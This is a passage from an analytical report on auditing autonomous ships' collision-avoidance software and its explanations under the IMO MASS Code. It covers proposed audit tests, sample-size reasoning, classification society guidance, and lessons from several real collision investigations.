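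| Survey | What the Code recommends |
|---|---|
| Initial | Complete inspection, verification and testing of the ship's autonomous and remote functions and its connection to each remote operations centre |
| Annual and intermediate | General inspection, verification and testing "as appropriate", including inspection of operational records |
| Renewal | Inspection, with tests, of the functions and connections |
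| Additional | A further survey after major repairs, renewals or modifications |

The dates follow those of the ship's other safety certificates, which normally run for up to five years. A remote operations centre has a separate certificate for each ship it operates, with surveys on the same pattern. The ship's certificate lapses if a survey is late or the ship changes flag.

Explanations fit best under operational records, but the Code doesn't specify which records a surveyor should inspect, or how many, so a surveyor could confirm that the log exists without reading any of the decisions recorded in it.

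Additional surveys should follow updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software system. This wording could miss an important kind of update, one that changes how the ship manoeuvres. In the crossing encounter, turning 30 degrees to starboard carries a penalty of 15 units and slowing down carries a penalty of 33. If an update raises the penalty for leaving the planned course from 10 to 30, the turn's total rises to 35 and the planner slows the ship down instead. The ship behaves differently, although the software is as compatible, secure and stable as before. IMO gives updates that may affect these three properties only as examples of major modifications, so a flag state can also include updates that change the ship's manoeuvres or the reasons for them.

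Between surveys, the company that operates the ship does much of the checking. Its safety management system, the set of procedures for running its ships safely, should cover autonomous functions and the screens people use to supervise them. The company should also verify internally that the procedures work. Officers should report false explanations through this system so that the company can pass the reports to the supplier.

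Besides traceability, paragraph II/10.5 recommends that software be auditable, with governance mechanisms for auditing it throughout its working life. The paragraph doesn't specify who should audit the software, how often or with what tests.

### What the VerifAI study proposed

Before the Code existed, Germany's maritime agency, the BSH, worked with Fraunhofer CML, a research centre for maritime logistics, on a study of how to verify AI-based equipment for ships. *VerifAI*, by Koch, Stach and colleagues, examines whether the EU's existing test procedures for marine equipment would suit such systems, and what to do if they do not. The study reflects research up to August 2022 and does not represent the BSH's views.

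The EU procedures consist of modules that check a sample design, the maker's quality control or individual products. Koch and colleagues found that none of these modules suited a trained model, and proposed adding a "module K" for AI. They also reviewed 18 products from 16 companies. All 18 used colour cameras, for which there was no IMO performance standard.

Module K treats the model as a black box. The maker splits the system into components, specifies the conditions in which each one works, and proposes a measure of success and a pass mark. The auditor then feeds each component data that the maker did not use in development, and compares the output with the right answer. The model must be frozen (no longer learning), because otherwise it could change after the test.

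The study's running example is an invented camera system that must recognise at least 95 per cent of ships. In a test with 984 ships, as in the study's sample results, it could miss 49 and still pass. Its specification covers only cargo ships, so it could also pass without detecting any fishing boats. An auditor therefore has to question the specification and the pass mark as well as the score.

Test data are a problem because the auditor needs images that the maker has never used. Koch and colleagues considered altering real images, for example by mirroring them or adding objects, and generating new ones with game engines or AI. They expect altered real images to work best, but the evidence they cite is about training models rather than testing them.

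They recommend repeating the audit after a set time or after a change to the software, the hardware or the conditions of use. Even a frozen model can become less accurate, for example because ships begin to look different. In *VerifAI*, a 2024 journal article written with BSH staff, Stach, Koch and colleagues add that a repeat audit can cover only the components that changed. This saves work, but it is risky if other components depend on the changed one. For example, a new tracker may give an unchanged planner less accurate speeds.

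The study leaves out explainable AI on the grounds that regulators need to know "whether" a system works, while "how" it works is a question for manufacturers. This black-box approach is a reasonable way to test a camera. It can also be extended to explanations, because an explanation on a supervisor's screen is an output too, and an auditor can check whether it is true as long as there is a way to establish the right answer.

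### What classification societies add

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and survey them, often on behalf of flag states. The MASS Code refers to a requirement for computer-based systems from their international association (IACS, 2023). The requirement divides duties by role and by phase of the system's life, and emphasises managing software changes.

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) come closer to an audit of explanations. The French society recommends that developers evaluate a model on eight dimensions, including explainability, robustness and whether people understand its output. For each dimension, the developer should choose a measure, justify it, set an acceptable score and report the result. The operator should then repeat the evaluation with real data from service.

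The guidelines include sample scores for accuracy and robustness but none for explainability. They give SHAP as an example of how to evaluate explainability, but SHAP produces explanations and does not measure whether they are true. A developer could meet the recommendation by producing a chart for each decision and setting its own pass mark. Bureau Veritas can question or reject the acceptance criteria for a system in operation, so it has some recourse if they are too lenient.

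The guidelines also cover small updates more thoroughly than the Code does. Every update should go through each stage of development again, with new evaluation and validation reports, and it needs a new approval if it affects the conditions the system was designed for. However, the guidelines exclude AI that follows fixed, hand-written rules. They would apply to a learned policy such as Yoshioka and Hashimoto's, but probably not to a scoring planner with hand-set penalties, even though the planner's explanations are easier to test.

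The Norwegian classification society DNV has had a set of class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships since January 2025. A notation is an entry in a ship's class record showing that it meets particular rules. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes the notations as combining a risk-based process with functional requirements. They are a response to case-by-case approval, which Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV write led to inconsistent interpretations of what safety requires. Under case-by-case approval, two suppliers with equally good explanations could face quite different audits.

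### Five tests for explanations

None of these documents sets out a complete audit of explanations. One could consist of the following tests.

| Test | What the auditor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Reruns a random sample of recorded decisions | The penalties do not support the reason on the screen |
| Stability | Shifts the tracked ships by amounts within the sensors' usual error | The reason changes although the manoeuvre and the type of encounter do not |
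| Rule citations | Compares the cited rule with the one experienced navigators choose | The rule does not apply to the encounter |
| Comprehension | Asks officers to predict what the system would do if one detail changed | Officers predict no better with the explanation than without it |
| Faulty proposals | Mixes wrong proposals into simulator sessions | Supervisors accept more of them than the risk assessment assumes |

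The auditor should draw the replay sample, because a company that chooses its own records can leave out unfavorable ones. The auditor should also review decisions that a supervisor overrode, but count them separately, because they are more likely to involve errors and would distort the overall rate.

Stability matters most near the boundary between two rules. Suppose another ship approaches from almost straight ahead. If the tracker's estimate of its course wavers by a degree, the planner may switch between classifying the encounter as head-on and as crossing. Own ship turns to starboard either way, but the screen alternates between Rule 14 and Rule 15. Rule 14 of the COLREGs requires a ship in doubt to assume that the encounter is head-on, and the test would show that the planner lacks this provision. But a system that always displayed "Avoiding a collision" would also be stable, so this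 test is of little use without the others.

An explanation can also pass the replay test and still cite the wrong rule. If the planner treats an encounter in fog as an ordinary crossing, its penalties will be consistent with an explanation that cites Rule 15, and only someone who knows the rules will notice that Rule 19 applies. The auditor should include plenty of such encounters, even if they are rare at sea. Two navigators should judge each one separately, because an encounter they disagree on is a poor test of the software.

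To test comprehension, an auditor could ask officers to read the explanation for the starboard turn and then predict what the system would do if the other ship were 3 knots slower. A comparison group would answer the same question without the explanation. If explanations raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 80 per cent, the auditor would need about 80 answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Several answers from one officer provide less information than the same number from different officers, so a panel of four is too small. IMO recommends involving remote operators in validation before certification, which would be a convenient time to run this test.

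Small samples also limit the test with faulty proposals. If supervisors accept 3 of 20 wrong proposals, the observed rate is 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. If they accept 30 of 200, the interval narrows to about 10 to 21 per cent. The wrong proposals should be rare within each session, as they would be on a normal watch.

### How many encounters are enough

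Suppose an auditor checks n encounters and finds no failure. If the true chance of failure in each encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

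p ≈ 3/n

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula). If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4,700. If the supplier fixes the fault, the earlier encounters no longer count, because they involved different software.

Suppose own ship has to avoid another ship 500 times a year, including ten times in fog. The table shows what a record with no failures would establish. The same calculation applies whether a failure means a bad manoeuvre or a false explanation.

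| Clean record | Encounters | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| One ship in fog, one year | 10 | 26% |
| One ship, one month | 42 | 7% |
| One ship, one year | 500 | 0.6% |
| Twelve ships, one month | 500 | 0.6% |
| Twelve ships, six months | 3,000 | 0.1% |

An annual audit of one ship would therefore need six clean years to reach 1 in 1,000. If the supplier updates the software every month, each version gets only 42 encounters before the next one replaces it, and 72 ships would have to run the same version to reach the target within a month. A surveyor who finds only the 30 days of data that the Code sets as a minimum has just about 41 encounters to examine.

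Collisions are far too rare for this method. IMO's standard for approval is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the Code gives no figure for that level. If conventional ships collided once in 50,000 such encounters, one autonomous ship would need 300 years without a collision to show that it was no worse. Auditors therefore also have to count more frequent events, such as late turns, small passing distances and false explanations.

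Live trials are usually much shorter. Lloyd's Register (2026) tested an AI navigation system from Orca AI on a five-day container-ship voyage from Italy to Malta. Even with 20 encounters a day, five days without a failure would show only that the failure rate per encounter was below about 3 per cent. Such a trial can still show how a system performs alongside a crew in busy water.

The encounters also have to be independent. Successive plans within an encounter share the same ships, weather and sensor errors, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Counting each plan as a separate test would overstate the evidence. At 180 plans per encounter, the planner that Jose and colleagues used would reach 3,000 tests in 17 encounters. Meeting the same ferry every morning also adds less evidence than the same number of independent encounters.

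A terminal can collect evidence on its berth plans faster. One that handles 20 ships a day makes 7,300 allocations a year, and an auditor can rerun the solver to test the reason given for each. Counting the 365 daily plans is safer, because the allocations within a plan depend on each other. If the auditor finds no false reason in a year, they can estimate that fewer than 0.8 per cent of plans contain one.

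### Simulation and continuous monitoring

Simulation is the obvious way to get 3,000 encounters between monthly updates. At 15 minutes each, they take 750 hours of simulated time, or 15 hours on a computer running at 50 times normal speed. The 3/n bound applies to encounters like the simulated ones. If the simulator's fishing boats always hold their course, the result is little evidence about encounters with boats that change course.

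The encounters also need to be a random sample of realistic traffic. A deliberate search for collisions, like that of Sitorus and colleagues, is better at finding failures, but if it finds none, that result can't go into the formula. An auditor should use both methods and report the results separately.

The most efficient way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same encounters and compare the results. Suppose that, out of 3,000 encounters, the new version chooses a different manoeuvre in 40 and gives a different reason for the same manoeuvre in 12. A person can examine all 52 in a day or two. The other 2,948 need no new review, although any faults the old version had in those encounters remain. The auditor should keep some encounters secret and replace them regularly, or the supplier may end up tuning the planner to the test.

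Simulation can't replace people in the tests of comprehension and of faulty proposals. Repeating these tests every month would be impractical, so an owner could run them once a year and whenever an update changes the screen or the wording of explanations.

Continuous monitoring uses real traffic, including behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. DNV (2026) argues that one-time assurance is not enough for AI because models, data and operating conditions change. It calls for real-time monitoring and regularly updated evidence. According to the shipping magazine Naftika Chronika, classification societies increasingly monitor AI systems for drift and check that their outputs are explainable. On a ship with a scoring planner, software could check every explanation against the stored penalties within seconds, so the auditor would not need to sample explanations for that test.

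Monitoring overrides is slow to detect gradual changes on a single ship. If supervisors normally override 2 per cent of manoeuvres and an update doubles that rate, one ship would go from about one override a month to about two, which could easily be chance. Across twelve ships the number would rise from 10 to 20, which is much easier to detect. Owners who share a supplier would therefore benefit from pooling their records.

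A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because supervisors may have stopped checking the system. Bureau Veritas recommends monitoring how much operators rely on a system, but only the test with faulty proposals can show whether supervisors still catch its mistakes.

### Independence and access to the software

Shipowners usually choose and pay the classification society that surveys their ships. DNV describes itself as a third-party verifier that supports both the flag state and the party seeking approval for an autonomous ship. Members of its approval team have also advised flag states in the IMO talks on the MASS Code. Their experience is valuable because few people know these systems well, but this advisory work also means that one organisation may help to shape a rule and later judge whether a ship meets it.

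People who advised on a design should not audit it, and the auditor should send the report to the flag state and the owner at the same time. Bureau Veritas recommends documenting conflicts of interest among those who develop and operate a system, and how those conflicts were addressed. It would make sense to document auditors' conflicts of interest in the same way.

Stach and colleagues note that manufacturers withhold sensitive details of their systems. But none of the five tests requires source code. In the VerifAI proposal, the manufacturer provides each component in a form that the auditor can run. To test the explanations, the auditor must also be able to change the inputs, switch off individual penalties and read the separate scores. Comparing the audited software's hash with the one in the ship's decision records would show whether the ship ran the same version.

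Source code becomes important when a test fails and the auditor has to check the supplier's explanation of the fault. An independent expert could then inspect the relevant part on the supplier's premises, as with a replay. The owner should secure the right to this inspection in the purchase contract, because a supplier has little reason to grant it after a failed test.

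## What explanations can and cannot show after an accident

Unlike an auditor, who can sample many encounters, an accident investigator has only the one that went wrong. Investigators in the United States and the United Kingdom have examined three collisions that involved small uncrewed vessels between August 2024 and September 2025. All three happened before the MASS Code took effect, and the vessels were far below its 500-ton threshold. In the two cases with published findings, the software never chose between avoiding manoeuvres, so there was no such choice to explain.

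### Baltimore: a test with collision avoidance off

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel ran into a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water moments before impact, and the scull was a total loss. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the vessel's anti-collision system to be off, and a reduced crew was observing from another boat just north of the collision site. The U.S. Coast Guard identified five key contributing factors, more than an explanation of one decision could cover.

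Such an account would hardly have changed the findings. The vessel failed to avoid the scull because its testers had disabled the function that might have steered it clear. An investigator can learn this from the test plan, the vessel's settings or the crew. A log of which functions were on, and when, would settle any disagreement between these sources.

The harder questions are why the test took place where people row, what the observers could do to stop the vessel, and how quickly they could do it. At 10 knots, a vessel covers about 30 metres in the six seconds an observer might need to notice a scull and press a stop button. The answers depend on choices about the site and crew that people made before the vessel left the dock.

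A developer can also leave the anti-collision system running during such a test but disconnect it from the rudder, so that the log records what the system detected and what it would have done. In Baltimore, this might have shown whether the system could detect a low, narrow scull, and an alarm from it might have warned the observers. But the reason the vessel kept going would have been the same.

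### Lake Erie: a vessel holding its position

Three days later, a 45-foot motor yacht ran over an uncrewed survey vessel about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The survey vessel, a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48 belonging to a research laboratory of the US agency NOAA, got caught in the yacht's starboard propeller pod and was a total loss of about $186,000. The yacht needed about $100,000 of repairs, and its operator had minor injuries.

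The vessel was in a mode that returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. A remote pilot working from home was responsible for it. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the vessel's navigational cameras and video recording were off. NOAA said at the time that someone checked the vessel remotely every 20 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*.

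The yacht was making about 20 knots, so it would cover 6.7 nautical miles between two checks. If the pilot could have noticed the yacht from 3 miles away, nine minutes before the impact, the chance of a check falling within those nine minutes was less than half. Even a well-timed check would probably have missed the yacht, because the cameras were off and the yacht was not sending an AIS signal.

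The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings on 27 October 2026. Only about a foot of the vessel's hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves. Its fibreglass hull probably returned little radar energy, and it could not sound a warning. The vessel broadcast its position by AIS, but the yacht was not receiving it. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) states that the yacht had no AIS and that its radar mast was folded down, while The Maritime Executive says the equipment was not turned on. In either case, the yacht complied with the rules for a boat of its size.

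The NTSB also found that NOAA had not adequately assessed the risk from local traffic, and that passive monitoring had left the vessel without a proper lookout. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) quotes the NTSB as saying that the vessel "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action".

Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) and Swanson both describe the six recommendations. The right-hand column of the table lists the finding most directly relevant to each recommendation.

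| Recipient | Recommendation | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Coast Guard | Develop national standards for perceptibility, collision avoidance and safe navigation | No industry-wide standard specifically addressed these subjects |
| U.S. Coast Guard | Put those standards into federal regulations | Two Coast Guard policy documents, in draft since 2020 and 2021, were still unpublished |
| NOAA | Revise its policies so that other mariners can perceive its uncrewed vessels | The vessel was hard to see, hear or detect electronically |
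| NOAA | Test whether the operators of typical local boats can detect each vessel | Those boats were unlikely to pick it up by radar or AIS |
| NOAA | Monitor each vessel as closely as its actual autonomy, mode and location require | The pilot was only passively monitoring a vessel that could not avoid traffic |
| SeaTrac | Modify the SP-48 to make it easier to perceive | About a foot of hull showed above the water |

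None of the six is about explanations. A faithful explanation of the software's behaviour would have been something like "Within 150 feet of the waypoint, no action needed". An investigator could learn from it at most that the software took no account of other boats, and a design document can show that for every voyage.

The same information would have been more useful before the collision. A permanent notice on the pilot's screen reading "Holding position. Does not avoid traffic" would have been transparent about what the system does, and it might have prompted someone to turn on the cameras. Video could also have shown whether an attentive pilot would have had time to act, though the NTSB did not need it to conclude that the monitoring was inadequate.

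Two days after the collision, NOAA (2024) recorded the Coast Guard's first requests, which were for details of the vessel's operations, characteristics, lighting and collision-avoidance system. All of these concern how the vessel was built and used.

### Greater Gabbard: a wreck on the seabed

On 19 September 2025 at 12:13, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe in England. The 22.4-metre Iceni Legend was taking people to a wind turbine, and the 4.58-metre X18 was carrying out an underwater survey. Iceni Legend took on water through its damaged port bow but got back to port without help, and none of the six people on board was hurt. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

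These facts come from the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The interim report gives no cause and does not describe what data survived. By September 2026, MAIB had finished investigating and was drafting the full report, which it planned to send to the parties involved for 30 days of consultation. It had not published the full report by early December.

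It also leaves open who or what was steering X18, which largely determines whether an explanation could matter. If the vessel was following a preset survey line and had no ability to avoid traffic, the case resembles the one on Lake Erie. If a remote operator was choosing its course, investigators need the operator's account and a copy of what was on their screen. An explanation of a particular manoeuvre would be worth reconstructing only if software was deciding how to avoid other vessels.

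Any data that X18 stored only on board are on the seabed with it. Data that it sent ashore may survive, as may Iceni Legend's records and the memories of the people aboard. The damage shows roughly how the vessels collided, with Iceni Legend's port bow meeting X18's starboard side, but it does not show whether either vessel had detected the other. Riviera gives Iceni Legend's top speed as 32 knots. At that speed, a crew that first saw a small boat half a mile ahead would have less than a minute to avoid it. MAIB has not published the actual speed.

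Riviera also reports that X18 was one of 31 uncrewed vessels that its operator, XOCEAN, was running. If another of the 31 has the same sensors and software, investigators could take it to sea, drive a similar boat towards it in similar weather and record what it detects. This test would not prove what X18 detected on the day, but it could help investigators a good deal and would not depend on recovering the wreck.

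The findings on a US Navy test on 23 June 2025 would depend more on software records. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), an uncrewed vessel under tow reportedly received an inadvertent command, accelerated and capsized its support boat. The reported causes include human error, software failures and a breakdown in communication between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. An investigator would want to know which program sent the command, when, and why the vessel accepted it while under tow. They could learn most of this from a log of messages with their senders and times, but not from a comparison of alternative manoeuvres, because probably nobody was choosing between manoeuvres.

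### One decision and many causes

Now suppose the crossing encounter ends in a collision while the collision-avoidance system is fully switched on. The tracker has stopped receiving updates on the crossing ship, so it estimates the ship's position using 9 knots, the speed in the last AIS message. But the ship has sped up to 12 knots.

With **v** = (−9, −12), **r**·**v** is −63 and |**v**|² is 225. The calculated TCPA is about 17 minutes and the CPA distance is 0.6 nautical miles. The owner's limit is half a mile, so the planner holds its course. The screen shows "Keeping course: other ship passes 0.6 miles astern", but the ships collide after 15 minutes.

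The explanation is faithful, since that distance is why the planner did nothing. An investigator needs to find out more. All the answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did own ship hold its course? | The planner calculated a passing distance of 0.6 miles | Explanation and decision record |
| Why was the distance wrong? | The tracker was using an old speed | Tracks, compared with the recorded radar picture |
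| Why was there no alert? | The settings let a track go 20 minutes without an update | Settings file and design documents |
| Why did the supervisor not notice? | Two other ships needed attention at the same time | Log of the remote operations centre, and an interview |
| Why did testing not find the fault? | No test combined a lost radar track with a change of speed | Verification and validation plan, and test reports |

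The explanation answers only the question in the top row. It is still useful because it shows that the planner's penalties were not at fault and points the investigator to the tracker. The tracker's symbol would drift away from the real ship at 3 knots, so after ten minutes the recorded radar picture would show the ship half a mile from where the planner placed it.

But someone who stopped at the explanation might conclude that the system had worked as designed. The recommendations that could prevent another such collision would come from the lower rows: a shorter age limit for tracks, fewer ships per supervisor, and another test. A planner may make 180 plans during an encounter like this one, so an investigator could spend weeks explaining them without reaching any of the causes in those rows.

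### What the words on the screen can prove

An explanation can help show why the software acted as it did, but only if it accurately describes how the software reached its decision. Even an inaccurate explanation can be evidence of what the supervisor knew, as long as it is the text that was on the screen. If the screen showed a passing distance of 0.6 miles, the supervisor had a reason to leave the course alone, even if the planner held course for some other reason. Investigators therefore need the stored text and the time it appeared, because an explanation the supplier generates later, even a better one, does not show what the supervisor knew.

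A system's explanations can do well in an audit and still often be false when the system fails. Suppose a system handles 10,000 encounters and fails in 20 of them, and its explanations are false in 1 per cent of the successes and 25 per cent of the failures. An audit of a random sample would put the overall rate of false explanations at about 1 per cent, but an accident investigator examines one of the failures, where the chance is one in four. These figures are invented, but a similar gap is likely when a separate model produces the explanations, because unusual encounters are harder for the system to handle and its behaviour in them is harder for the other model to imitate. The surrogate model that Gjærum and colleagues built to explain a docking policy differed most from the policy in episodes where the policy failed.

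The choice of comparison matters just as much. Suppose own ship turned to starboard, but too late. The supplier could correctly show that the planner chose starboard over port because of Rule 15, but that would not explain the delay. The useful comparison is with the same turn five minutes earlier. The planner may never have evaluated that turn, because the other ship had not yet crossed its TCPA threshold. An explanation that compares the chosen manoeuvre with other candidates cannot show this, but the settings file can. The investigator should therefore choose the comparison, and ask why the system acted when it did as well as why it turned to starboard.

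### What the sensors missed

If the tracker missed a fishing boat, the investigator needs evidence other than the system's explanation to establish that the boat was there and to determine whether the sensors could have detected it.

The NTSB faced the same problem with a human operator after an accident on Lake Erie. The yacht's operator had six decades of boating experience but never saw the vessel. Asking him why he did not steer around it would not have explained the accident, because he had never decided whether to. The investigators instead looked at the hull's height and material, the waves and the time of day, and concluded that he had little chance of spotting the vessel.

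The same approach works for a camera or a radar. Investigators can look for the boat in the stored video, measure its radar return and run the detection software on images of similar boats in similar light. If the boat is easy to see in the video, the detection software needs improvement, but if it is invisible there, the ship may need another sensor or the boat may need a reflector.

Explanations of berth plans are similarly limited by the solver's data. If a ship grounds at its berth because silt has built up since the last depth survey, the explanation will correctly show that the recorded depth met the limit, but only a new survey will show that the actual depth did not.

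### What would have happened otherwise

After a collision, people ask whether another manoeuvre would have prevented it. Replaying the planner is not enough to answer this, because nobody knows how the other ship would have responded.

If the 30-degree starboard turn takes effect five minutes into the crossing encounter, the ships are 2.8 miles apart at that moment. The table gives the passing distance for three responses by the other ship at the same moment, assuming its speed stays at 12 knots.

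| Other ship's response | Passing distance |
|---|---|
| Keeps its course | 0.7 nautical miles |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 1.4 nautical miles |
| Turns 30° to port | 0, a collision about 7 minutes later |

Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship must not turn to port for a ship on its own port side if circumstances allow, so the last response is the least likely. It is still possible, because ships that collide have often broken a rule already. A simulator that keeps the other ship on its course would report only the 0.7 miles and leave out the other two outcomes.

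A statement such as "an earlier turn would have prevented the collision" is a prediction. It is more convincing if it holds for most of the responses to that turn that experienced navigators consider plausible. Investigators should publish those responses with the result so readers can see which assumptions it depends on.

### The supplier's tools

The supplier is usually the company best able to replay a decision, and it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable result. It can influence the outcome without falsifying anything, by choosing which alternatives to compare, how the simulated ship responds to the rudder and what counts as a near match between the replay and the log.

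Investigators still need the supplier's engineers, since few other people will know the system. A sensible order is to copy the logs and software before anyone uses them, agree in writing on which questions to ask, and then let the supplier operate the tools with an investigator present. Agreeing on the questions first matters most, because otherwise a supplier could try ten comparisons and present only the two that look best.

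Some evidence is never under the supplier's control. The other ship has its own radar and AIS records, and shore stations may have recorded the radio. If a ship announces its intended manoeuvre by radio, everyone recording the channel has a dated record of that intention. Such announcements would be easy to add to a protocol, although they do not prove why the system chose the manoeuvre.

### When people cannot explain themselves either

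A defender of opaque software can reply that investigators often cannot recover people's reasons for acting, and accept this as normal. MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026) covers a good example. The two ships collided on the morning of 24 October 2023 in the German Bight traffic separation scheme, an area with set lanes for ships. Verity sank, and five of its seven crew died.

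The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision Finds Vessels Did Not Follow Safety* (2026) reports that MAIB could not fully explore why Polesie's watchkeeper, or the staff of the local vessel traffic service, acted as they did, because Verity had no voyage data recorder, key members of its crew were dead, and interviews were restricted. The rules did not require a recorder on a ship of Verity's age and size.

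MAIB nevertheless called the accident "wholly avoidable". It reconstructed many of the actions and conversations, and found that Verity had to keep clear of Polesie. Both watchkeepers accepted needlessly small passing distances, then acted too late and too weakly for others to notice. The traffic service also intervened late and did not use standard phrases. Investigators did not need to know anyone's private reasons to reach these findings, and they could judge an autonomous ship's late turn in the same way, from its track and the COLREGs.

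An investigation can be useful without establishing people's reasons, but the gap limits what it can recommend. MAIB recommended that the companies remind their crews to follow the rules. It could advise little else without knowing why experienced people had ignored them. If investigators had found that the watchkeeper misread a display or thought the other ship had agreed to turn, they might have been able to recommend a more specific remedy. MAIB also recommended that the Isle of Man Ship Registry propose extending the requirement to carry voyage data recorders, so it did not treat the missing evidence as acceptable.

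In *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat*, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board recommended recorders for the whole cutter fleet because investigators would have learned more from vessel data and bridge audio.

People can also report things that nobody thought to record in a log. In March 2024, the supply vessel Jack Edwards veered out of its lane at Georgetown in Guyana and collided with a cargo ship. Its systems did not log steering alarms (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Two of the mates told investigators that the alarms had been frequent and that people had told them this was normal. A log would have shown how often the alarms sounded, but not that the crew had learned to ignore them.

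An engineer can rerun software with one input changed, which is impossible with a watchkeeper, who may also forget details or answer more guardedly after legal advice. A supplier that records nothing gives up this advantage to save a little storage. Losing the software's records also matters more than losing one officer's reasons, because the same planner may be steering fifty ships, and a fault that nobody can trace on one ship will remain on the other forty-nine. Human reasoning is therefore a fair standard for deciding whether investigators can reach a conclusion, but a poor one for deciding what a supplier should record.

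### Safety investigation and liability

MAIB investigates only to prevent future accidents. Its interim report on X18 quotes the UK's 2026 regulations, under which an investigation does not aim to determine liability, or to apportion blame except as far as prevention requires. The report is inadmissible in court proceedings about liability unless MAIB's chief inspector or a court decides otherwise. MAIB (2024) put a similar notice on its interim report about Verity, under Isle of Man law.

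Criminal and safety investigations can run at the same time. Marine Industry News' *North Sea collision* reports that police arrested the captain of the container ship Solong on suspicion of gross negligence manslaughter after it collided with the tanker Stena Immaculate in the North Sea in March 2025. MAIB carried out its own safety investigation alongside the police one.

Even if an accident investigation report cannot be used in court, the ship's records may still be, because a party to a lawsuit can usually request them from the owner or the supplier under the court's rules. The investigation and the lawsuit may then use the same decision record, but investigators and courts need different things from it.

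If a 20-minute limit for old tracks might have contributed to the collision, safety investigators can recommend a shorter one without settling whether it would have prevented the collision. A court usually has to decide whether a particular person or company failed in a duty and whether that failure caused the loss, so the passing distances in the replay matter much more there. If the alleged fault is a late alert, the defence can argue that the other ship might have turned to port and made an earlier manoeuvre fail too.

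The explanation on the screen can also affect liability in court. If it was false, the supervisor can argue that the system misled them, and the supplier may be liable. If it was accurate and complete, the supervisor approved the manoeuvre knowing the risk, provided they had enough time and a real alternative.

A supplier whose explanations may appear in court has reason to keep them vague. An explanation such as "Manoeuvre complies with COLREGs" is hard to use against anyone, but it is also useless to a supervisor. A buyer can prevent this by specifying what each explanation must contain. A flag state could also promise not to penalise a company merely for reporting a false explanation, so that reports reach other ships with the same software.

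### Which evidence to seek first

Investigators should start with whatever will disappear soonest, and leave the reconstruction of reasons until they know what the system was doing. The following order suits most collisions that involve an autonomous or remotely operated ship:

1. **Stop the losses.** Secure the logs and video on the ship and ashore, and ask the other ship, the traffic service and nearby vessels to keep theirs. Tell the supplier not to update the software. A protected recorder capsule may overwrite its data after 48 hours.
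2. **Find out what was on.** Establish the mode, the settings, the software versions and who had control. In Baltimore and on Lake Erie, this was enough to show that the software could not have avoided the collision.
3. **Establish what was there.** Reconstruct both tracks from sources that do not depend on the collision-avoidance system, and compare them with what the system tracked. A missed or misplaced ship will show up here.
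4. **Talk to people early.** Ask the supervisor what they saw and expected before showing them the log, because people tend to adjust their memories to fit a record. Then compare the two.
5. **Read the documents.** The test plan, the risk assessment and the staffing plan show what people had foreseen, and which limits they had accepted.
6. **Replay the decision.** The earlier steps show which inputs are worth changing.

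Investigators should not delay interviews for the technical work, so two teams may have to follow the list in parallel. If the ship has sunk, investigators should start with shore copies and a sister vessel, and a replay may be impossible.

Investigators should mostly leave testing the system's explanations to the last step. They should collect the stored text at the start with the other logs and ask the supervisor about it in the interview, but testing whether it was true takes time and working software. That test deserves priority when the early evidence shows that the system was on, tracked the other ship correctly and still chose badly. The fault then probably lies in the planner or its settings, and the owners of every other ship with the same version need to know before the next crossing.
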